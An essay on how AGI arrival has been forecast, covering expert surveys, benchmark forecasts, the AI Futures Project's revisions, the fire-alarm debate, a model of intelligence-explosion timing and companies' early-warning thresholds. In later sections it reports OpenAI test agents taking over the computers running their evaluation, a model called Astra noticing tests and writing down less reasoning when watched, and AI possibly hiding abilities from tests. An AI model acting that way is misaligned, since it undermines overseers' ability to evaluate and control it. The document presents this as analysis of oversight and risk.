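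The four organisers were about as well qualified as anyone could have been. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed the first mass-produced general-purpose computer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the proposal also broke the problem into sensible parts and anticipated several of the difficulties. Computers could already do mathematics that otherwise only highly skilled people could do, so the organisers had little reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English would be much harder.

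In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the human champion in a match in 1997, forty years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 machines were still far from being able to do that.

Also in 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that this optimism would fade. He argued that AI research kept repeating a pattern in which early successes led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Dreyfus had no background in computing, so by most measures of expertise the Dartmouth group was more credible, yet he was much closer to the truth. People remember Dreyfus largely because he was right, so his case doesn't show that outsiders forecast AI better than experts.

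### Always twenty years away

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the internet for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues analysed these dates and found them scattered over more than a century, with no sign of converging. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

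More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Simon's 1965 forecast fits this pattern, as does the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. If forecasters had been tracking real progress toward a fixed date, people writing in 2000 should have expected a shorter wait than people writing in 1960. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for the forecast to be checked quickly.

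The comparison between experts and other people is less reliable than the finding that predicted dates are scattered. AI Impacts later reported an error in the spreadsheet used for the comparison. The collection also leaves out people who never published their opinions, and Armstrong and colleagues mention slight evidence that experts who publish dates differ from the rest of their field.

We have good reason to expect experts to be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Research on expertise suggests that people develop sound judgement when they get quick feedback on similar cases. Weather forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody who forecasts AGI has ever seen it arrive. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress that needs steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs new insights. Their example of the second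 kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been unsolved since the nineteenth century, with no sound way to predict when someone would prove it.

A few early forecasts may still turn out well. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. Since about 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with what most people expected at the time. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions and found them surprisingly good, although his own grading of them was very inaccurate.

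### Two questions, 69 years apart

Surveying many experts should at least average out individual quirks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers, choosing people who have published at leading conferences. They asked about AI's arrival in two ways. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

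| Survey | Researchers | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The dates for jobs, on the right, should therefore be no later than the dates for tasks, on the left, but they are later by about a human lifetime.

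The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Researchers' answers also implied later dates when Grace's team named a year and asked for the probability than when it named a probability and asked for the year.

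If a small change in wording can move the median by 69 years, most researchers probably don't have a settled forecast. The surveys are better at showing how forecasts change over time, because Grace's team kept the wording the same. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

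The researchers did better with specific, nearer events. The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts about six years later and judged that, overall, the researchers had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress.

Even a careful forecaster's date for advanced AI can depend on whether the forecast is about what AI is able to do or the work it actually does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He separately estimates how much longer it will take before AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives even odds that this will take less than ten years. Adding his two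 medians gives 2044, a decade later than his median for AGI itself.

### Benchmarks that fell early

Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Simon's mistake, at least on test scores. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, predicted how well language models would do by 2025 on three tests. The tests covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long passages of text. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the models did much better than either group had expected. The experts had given these results probabilities of 21 to 44 percent, and the superforecasters 7 to 20 percent.

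Superforecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar events have happened and distrusting dramatic stories. This works for elections and wars but may work badly for a technology that is improving exponentially, because the recent trend is a better guide than the long-run average.

Forecasters have also overestimated some trends. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament that paid prizes for accuracy. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. They had therefore expected more investment in AI than there was, and less ability to result from it. Cotra made a similar mistake about algorithms in her biological anchors report.

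Some groups have also learned from earlier misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

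### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to eighteen months.

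Most of the formal forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
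| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a hard test may represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

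The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the successor to Grace's earlier ones, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

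Todd's overall ranking of the groups is less reliable than the individual misses, because the researchers, superforecasters and company leaders mostly answered different questions and he did not score them all by the same rule. He judged the leaders by their public statements. He also started from his own article and the panel he belonged to, so the selection reflects what he had chosen to forecast.

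The results also depend on when forecasts are scored. In October 2026, a forecast of AI progress by the end of the year could already be proved too low but not yet too high, so scoring forecasts before their deadlines turns up more underestimates than overestimates. Todd's own prediction that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem. Because human-level AI had not arrived, every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and none could yet be proved too late.

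The misses are also not independent. If AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters expected the old pace, that one error would make their forecasts too slow on mathematics, programming and time horizons, so five such misses are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Even so, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in the panel's survey of April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

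### What moved the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for others to follow how they have changed. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario. AI agents would improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting intelligence explosion would take AI past human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028.

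The forecasters behind *AI 2027* thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but many readers took it for the date they expected. The most likely year is different from the median, which is the date by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance of AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, a smaller chance in every other year, and a 75 percent chance of arriving after 2027. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers compared the team's old most likely year with a new median, and so exaggerated how much its forecast had changed.

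The table gives the two lead forecasters' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that the forecasters reported.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
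| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date in July 2025 after correcting errors in the team's model and after METR's trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November that events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* story. The new December model's forecast for full automation of programming was three to five years later than the old model's. The AI Futures Project says its views changed more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence.

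In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because of recent AI progress. METR had improved its time-horizon tests, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough to cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. With doublings every four months, the lower requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier. Lifland's median for that milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project also cited the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue.

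**The forecasts hardly changed in August 2026.** The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added forecasts based on programmers' productivity and on company revenue. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the new forecasts agreed closely with the one based on time horizons. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since the same people had guessed the inputs to all three, and they admitted that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

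In the same update, the forecasters graded *AI 2027* itself and found that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the story. The story had been right about revenue and the spread of automated programming. The forecasters admitted that China had not pooled its AI companies' efforts as predicted, and that the public had paid AI less attention than they expected. Such an average can hide important differences. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that an earlier grade of 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the team's own estimate, AI was then speeding up research by only 17 percent as much as predicted, and the speed of research matters most for an intelligence explosion.

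In November 2026, the forecasts moved much earlier because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the company's rate of progress by about 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

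All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

They reached these dates partly by extending recent trends and partly by filtering the simulated futures from their old model. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR had found, and looked at when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in those.

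| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date and is the most sensitive to an error in METR's estimate. Almost none of the simulated futures matched that estimate, so the ones that remained were unusual, fast-moving cases. If the true speed-up was nearer 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, the filter kept the wrong futures. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the expected date became later. The other methods provide little independent check because most also rely on information from Anthropic.

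The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The team was unclear about this until August, when it adopted an assumption of this kind, so earlier dates are not strictly comparable with later ones. The assumption also means that the forecast will not have failed if governments or companies restrict AI and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher.

### The November forecasts and their critics

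Paul Christiano became the best-known critic of sudden takeoff by arguing that progress would be gradual. Patel's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* reports that he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, and 40 percent by 2040, of an AI capable of building a structure around the sun to collect its energy. By November 2026, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. The forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't measure exactly how much his view changed, but he clearly came to expect advanced AI much sooner.

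Christiano gave his reasons in three public lectures in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and that the same might happen in machine learning. He acknowledged that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and effort. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This forecast concerns control as well as arrival, so someone could accept his dates but think the danger much smaller.

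Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. In thezvi, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even the people most worried about AI usually thought extreme dangers were a few years away rather than a few months.

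Others doubt the whole approach. Naam argues that OpenAI's in-house data contradict the forecasts, because the real research tasks that AI could complete lengthened far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This is the most serious objection to the November dates, since a superhuman AI researcher has to do real research. But the data cover only a few months, and Anthropic, where METR measured the doubling, has not published comparable data.

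Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI have been badly wrong and have mainly helped AI companies raise money. He is right that AI has not yet met any demanding definition of AGI, but his record on narrower questions is worse, as Schmidt's forecast about mathematics shows. Hanania's position in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* fits the record better. He accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and asks why the economic growth and job losses that many of them also predicted have not appeared.

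Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", which it described as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave his own version of this milestone about a 6 percent chance of arriving by then. In October 2026, METR and Anthropic's staff still agreed that AI could not make the most important contributions to training a model without people. Unless that changes within weeks, Anthropic's prediction will have been too early. It was still much closer than that of a researcher who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous problem in mathematics.

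### Overreaction or learning

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later for most of 2025 and then earlier for most of 2026. Other people's did too. Wiblin (2026) describes how forecast dates across the field became sooner early in 2025, after OpenAI released its first models that reason before answering, and by the end of the year had moved later than where they started. A good forecaster's dates would also move back and forth, so these shifts don't show that forecasters follow fashion.

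Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. If one is going to arrive that year, the forecaster expects a 50 percent chance that somebody will find progress doubling in late 2026. If not, the forecaster puts that chance at 5 percent. If somebody does find it, the forecaster should raise the estimate for 2027 from 10 percent to 53 percent. If nobody does, the estimate should fall to about 6 percent. Such a forecaster will usually become a little more sceptical as the months pass, but will occasionally become much less sceptical all at once.

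How much the forecast should rise depends on how much more likely the finding is if a superhuman AI researcher is on the way than if one is not. If progress had a 20 percent chance of doubling even without one on the way, the finding should raise the forecast only to 22 percent. People who think the November revisions were too large can argue that other causes might have doubled Anthropic's pace, or that nobody outside the company can check the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

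By this standard, the April 2026 revision looks reasonable. In December, Kokotajlo had listed the evidence that would lead him to forecast an earlier date, including benchmark trends that kept their pace and company revenue that grew at least fourfold in 2026. Benchmarks kept their pace, and revenue was growing fast enough. The 2025 move to later dates looks worse, because much of it came from fixing errors in the model. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the flawed model will have given a better date than its replacement, partly by luck.

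November is harder to judge. Mowshowitz argues that people who changed their minds a great deal should have done so months earlier. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Forecasters had a reason to wait for METR, an outside assessor, because Anthropic was describing itself. But those who gave Anthropic's figure some credence should already have partly updated their forecasts.

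Over a longer period, the forecasters have reacted too slowly. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and he then moved it earlier five times in a row, to 2031. Kokotajlo's forecast went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Cotra's moved from the 2050s to 2040 within two years of publishing her report, according to Astral Codex Ten. People who repeatedly revise in the same direction could usually have done better by moving further the first time. Lifland was cautious because he suspected that people who choose to work on AI safety are inclined to expect AI soon, which was a sensible worry but made his forecasts less accurate.

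None of this shows who is right about 2027, and what happens that year will be weaker evidence than people expect. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 45 percent. If it arrives, the result favours the first forecaster by odds of only four to three.

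## How much warning to expect, and how to act without a date

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people can't count on a clear sign of dangerous AI early enough to prepare for it. With such a sign, they could prepare without knowing when the AI will arrive.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They gave students a questionnaire and piped smoke into the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups.

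Yudkowsky thinks people dislike looking frightened of something harmless, so they stay calm while they watch one another. A fire alarm gets them moving even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He concluded that people would need a similar public signal before they acted on AI.

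Yudkowsky did not expect experts to provide a warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed energy from splitting atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he started one himself. Yudkowsky thinks experts make these mistakes because a problem nobody can yet solve feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Most experts also know less than the leading team, and they tend to judge the remaining work by today's tools, which can improve quickly. He estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

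These examples all come from technologies that did arrive. People who said in 1970 that fusion power was decades away were right. Yudkowsky accepts that such forecasts are sometimes true, but if experts say "fifty years" equally often whether a technology is near or far, the forecast is no evidence either way. A few anecdotes can't show how often experts say it in each case. Fermi is also an awkward example, because he left a 10 percent chance that he was wrong. As the physicist Leo Szilard remembered it, their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, but treating it as a "no" would have been a mistake.

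Yudkowsky got better evidence from a conference panel, where most of the AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested scoring 80 or 90 percent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The best systems at the time scored 50 to 60 percent, and AI reached about 90 percent in 2019, shortly after the two years were up. The researchers' hesitation suggests that their confidence about the longer term was not based on a detailed model of progress.

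Finally, Yudkowsky argued that people can explain away any sign that advanced AI is near. Some people thought that beating the world chess champion would require something close to general intelligence. After a computer did it, they could conclude that chess was easier than it had looked, and they were largely right. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky therefore expected the disagreement to continue until very near the end, so anyone who waited for agreement would start too late.

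### Grace's reply

In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace doubted that embarrassment was the main reason the students stayed in the smoke, because people may also take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Latané and Darley's interviews support her. The students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire, and suggested steam, air conditioning and even a "truth gas". If they were sincere, better evidence would have helped them more than permission to leave.

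She also pointed out that people have years to discuss AI, while the students had only minutes and hardly talked. Surveys, open letters and statements by respected scientists can each persuade a few more people to act, or make it easier for them, so people might not need a single alarm, which may never come.

The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. According to Christiano and Wiblin, this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. The software company Kilo reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on 18 August because it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. In September Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown.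 The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

It became respectable to say that AI might be dangerous soon well before everyone agreed. Yudkowsky had expected that even unmistakable signs would lead people to say only that AGI was perhaps ten or fifteen years away. By November, prominent forecasters were openly discussing 2027. But he was right that leading figures would still disagree about what to do.

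Embarrassment no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast and that many of the people building it agree. But a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Even a perfect alarm would not solve this problem. Students in a smoky room don't face it, because those who leave lose nothing to those who stay.

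### An explosion with random timing

The growth equation for AI software gives a single date on which progress diverges. Li and colleagues replace the equation's smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, so they can calculate how much the date could vary by chance alone and how soon an observer could recognise that progress was accelerating.

They assume that each improvement raises software quality by the same percentage. The wait for the next improvement is random, and a long wait doesn't make it more likely to come soon. Better software shortens the average wait by an amount that depends on λ − β, which they set at 0.39. They leave out shortages of chips and data, and the possibility that a change makes the software worse.

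In this model, luck affects when the explosion happens, but whether it happens still depends only on whether the returns to research, r, are above 1. The table gives the results for four sizes of improvement. In each case, the software starts improving at a rate that would double its quality about every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Average time to detection | Average time left |
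|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Short and long waits average out when progress consists of many small improvements, but when it consists of a few large ones, a single slow discovery can delay everything, and a couple of quick ones can bring the explosion within a year.

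The uncertainty also never shrinks relative to the time left, because each improvement shortens all the later waits by the same factor. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. The explosion is therefore 10 to 32 months away when doublings take 4.5 months, and about two to seven months away when they take one month. Even someone who knew every number in the model would still face a range whose latest date is about three times as far away as its earliest.

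The columns on detection describe an unusually well-informed observer, who sees each improvement as it happens and has to decide whether the waits are getting shorter. The observer already knows the starting pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. Early on, the expected waits are almost the same whether or not progress is accelerating. The difference grows with each improvement, and the strength of the evidence depends on the square of that difference, so most of the evidence comes late. If each improvement is 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them to limit the chance of error to 5 percent, and by then the software is 3.6 times as good as at the start. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but by then the software is 512 times as good and less than two months remain on average.

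Accelerating growth is therefore hard to recognise in time only if it comes in large steps. With small steps, the observer becomes confident while most of the time still remains. Real observers know much less than the observer in this model, because they don't know the underlying pace, and outsiders see a few AI releases a year rather than every improvement. But they have evidence that the model leaves out, such as staff interviews and records of how much research AI does.

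The same calculation shows when to start preparing. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and people want a 95 percent chance of finishing it before the explosion. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, they have to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. If doublings take 4.5 months, as the table assumes, they are already too late, because the explosion has a 14 percent chance of coming first. If each improvement raises quality by only 1 percent, that chance is practically zero.

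All this assumes that r is known. Li and colleagues also try a range of values for r, based on one published estimate, which gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because the explosion can take almost any length of time if r is barely above 1. An average date is therefore useless for planning, even for someone certain that the explosion is coming.

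### Alarms that companies set for themselves

A company can decide in advance what will count as an alarm and how it will respond. Anthropic has done this for the automation of AI research. As Cotra summarises the rule, the company reaches "dramatic acceleration" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development.

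In August Anthropic said it had not reached this early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the company had probably already met it.

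They could disagree because METR's rough estimate of a twofold speed-up fell exactly at the threshold. Two is a natural threshold, but if preparations must be finished by the time the speed-up reaches it, a warning set at the same point will come too late about half the time. Anthropic could allow for this by treating a measured speed-up of, say, 1.5 times as the signal to finish its preparations. This would produce more false alarms, but they would only lead the company to finish work it intends to do anyway.

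Reporting delays make the problem worse. Anthropic's report came out in August and described its models as of mid-July. Mowshowitz remarks in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long. METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. If progress was twice as fast as before, AI advanced as much in those sixteen weeks as it previously would have in more than seven months.

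One of Anthropic's measures shows how much can change between tests. It tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude can lead, which means completing most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. On average, it doubled at least once about every five and a half weeks. Someone who checked only each February would have recorded less than 1 percent in 2026 and not learned of the rise until February 2027.

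Continuous monitoring avoids this gap, but people still have to review what it finds. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, and its monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. About 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers. If the number of agents grew tenfold and they behaved no better, the reviewers would get about 500 a week.

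The tests are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Rodriguez, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A warning helps little if the company can choose to ignore it, and OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

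### How early the alarm must ring

Suppose that people measure some dangerous ability at regular intervals and know what level would be severe. After AI passes the alarm level, they may have to wait for the next test, then for the results, and then for the safeguard. The alarm must therefore ring this many doublings before the severe level:

(time between tests + time to report + lead time) ÷ doubling time

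If people test every six months, take two months to report the results and need a year to put the safeguard in place, they need 20 months of warning. An ability that doubles every four months will double five times in that period, so they must set the alarm at 1/32 of the severe level.

| Tests every | Reporting takes | Safeguard takes | Alarm level if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months |
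|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 12 months | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 12 months | 1/11 | 1/128 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | 1/7 | 1/45 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 1/2.4 | 1/6 |

In this example, cutting the lead time from twelve months to three helps more than testing monthly and reporting faster. People can shorten the lead time by doing slow work in advance, such as writing rules, hiring inspectors and rehearsing how to halt a training run.

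An alarm at a thousandth of the severe level would be nearly useless, because AI would probably have passed it already and most people would ignore it. If growth is that fast and the safeguard that slow, people have to start work on the safeguard without waiting for an alarm. The formula also assumes they know the severe level. If the AI might be hiding its abilities or the tests might miss them, the margin must be even larger.

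### Deciding before the date is known

The value of starting early depends on how likely the danger is to arrive in particular years. If a safeguard takes three years to develop, starting now instead of in two years helps only if the danger arrives between three and five years from now. The safeguard can't be ready in less than three years, and after five years it would be ready even with the later start.

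The numbers in this example are invented. Severe danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years, another 10 percent chance of arriving in the two years after that, and an 80 percent chance of arriving later. Without a safeguard, it would do $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard takes three years to build and costs $10 billion, whether it is started now or in two years. One started now would prevent 40 percent of the damage, because researchers would have to guess what the dangerous AI will be like. One started in two years would prevent 60 percent.

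| Plan | Expected damage prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep that version | $360 billion | $10 billion | $350 billion |
| Start in two years | $480 billion | $10 billion | $470 billion |
| Start now, then build the better version | $520 billion | $20 billion | $500 billion |

If people could build only one version, they should wait, because starting early would cover two more years but leave them with a worse safeguard for all the years after. If they can replace the early version, they should build both. They would waste the first $10 billion nine times out of ten, but it would still be worth spending, because it pays for itself if the chance of danger in the two-year window is above 2.5 percent.

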